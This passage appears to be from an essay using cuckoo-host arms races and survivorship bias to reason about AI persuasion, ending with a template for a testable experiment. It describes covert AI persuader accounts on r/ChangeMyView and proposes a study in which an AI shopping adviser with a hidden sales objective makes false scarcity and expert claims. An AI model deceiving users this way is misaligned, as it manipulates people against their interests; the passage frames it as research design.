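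The term "arms race" describes a series of responses between two sides, which may have very different success rates. Drongos probably reject more than nine in ten of the cuckoo eggs laid in their nests, while many hosts of the common cuckoo never reject a chick, and biologists call both contests arms races. Many people assume the sides are evenly matched, and a writer who makes this mistake may argue that people will keep up because detectors are improving too, without giving a success rate for either side.

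Survivorship bias is harder to notice, because nothing shows that evidence is missing. Suppose 100 pairs of host and parasite begin a contest. In 40 of them the parasite destroys its host and then dies out itself, in 30 the host shakes off the parasite, and in 30 the contest continues. A biologist who arrives later finds only the 30 active contests and could easily conclude that such contests tend to balance. Contests that have ended do sometimes leave traces, as with the rattling cisticola, which is probably a former host of the cuckoo finch.

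Evidence about AI persuaders has similar gaps. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView learned about the covert accounts only because the researchers told them, so similar accounts whose owners kept quiet would be missing from the record. Scams that failed on their first day are mostly missing too. Douglas ends *Optimisation* by asking how much weight to give the fact that humanity has survived so far. That survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to ask the question if humanity had died out.

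A population can also survive while many of its members do badly. Reed warblers kept nesting at Wicken Fen through the years when cuckoos were common, but each pair that raised a cuckoo lost its own brood. If a fraud took the savings of 1 pensioner in 200 each year, striking at random, about one in ten would have lost their savings after 20 years, but pensioners as a group would survive. Arguments that overlook this usually move from a premise about a species or a society to a conclusion about what will happen to you.

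### A template for a testable claim

A claim about AI persuasion can be tested if it specifies the tactic, the population, the measure, the date and the result that would refute it. The babblers lost interest in a repeated drongo alarm but not in a new one. In the example below, the prediction is that people dealing with an adviser that has a hidden sales objective will also lose interest in a repeated tactic but not in a new one.

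| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Tactic | An AI shopping adviser falsely claims that the worse of two products is about to sell out. After each choice, participants see that it didn't. For the third choice, half of them hear a different false claim, that most experts prefer the worse product |
| Population | 4,000 British adults who use a chatbot at least once a week |
| Measure | How much the false claim increases the share of people who choose the worse product, compared with an honest adviser |
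| Date | Results by 31 December 2027 |
| Refuted if | The repeated claim loses less than a quarter of its effect by the third choice, or the new claim works no better than the repeated one |

Half of the participants should start with the claim about experts and switch to the one about selling out, in case one claim is more persuasive than the other. The researchers should also decide in advance how precise the results must be, and treat any less precise result as inconclusive.

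The prediction could fail in two ways. If both claims keep their effect, people aren't learning from the deception even when they can see that the adviser was wrong. If both lose their effect together, people have learned to distrust the adviser whatever it claims, which would be a better defence than the babblers showed in the playback experiment.
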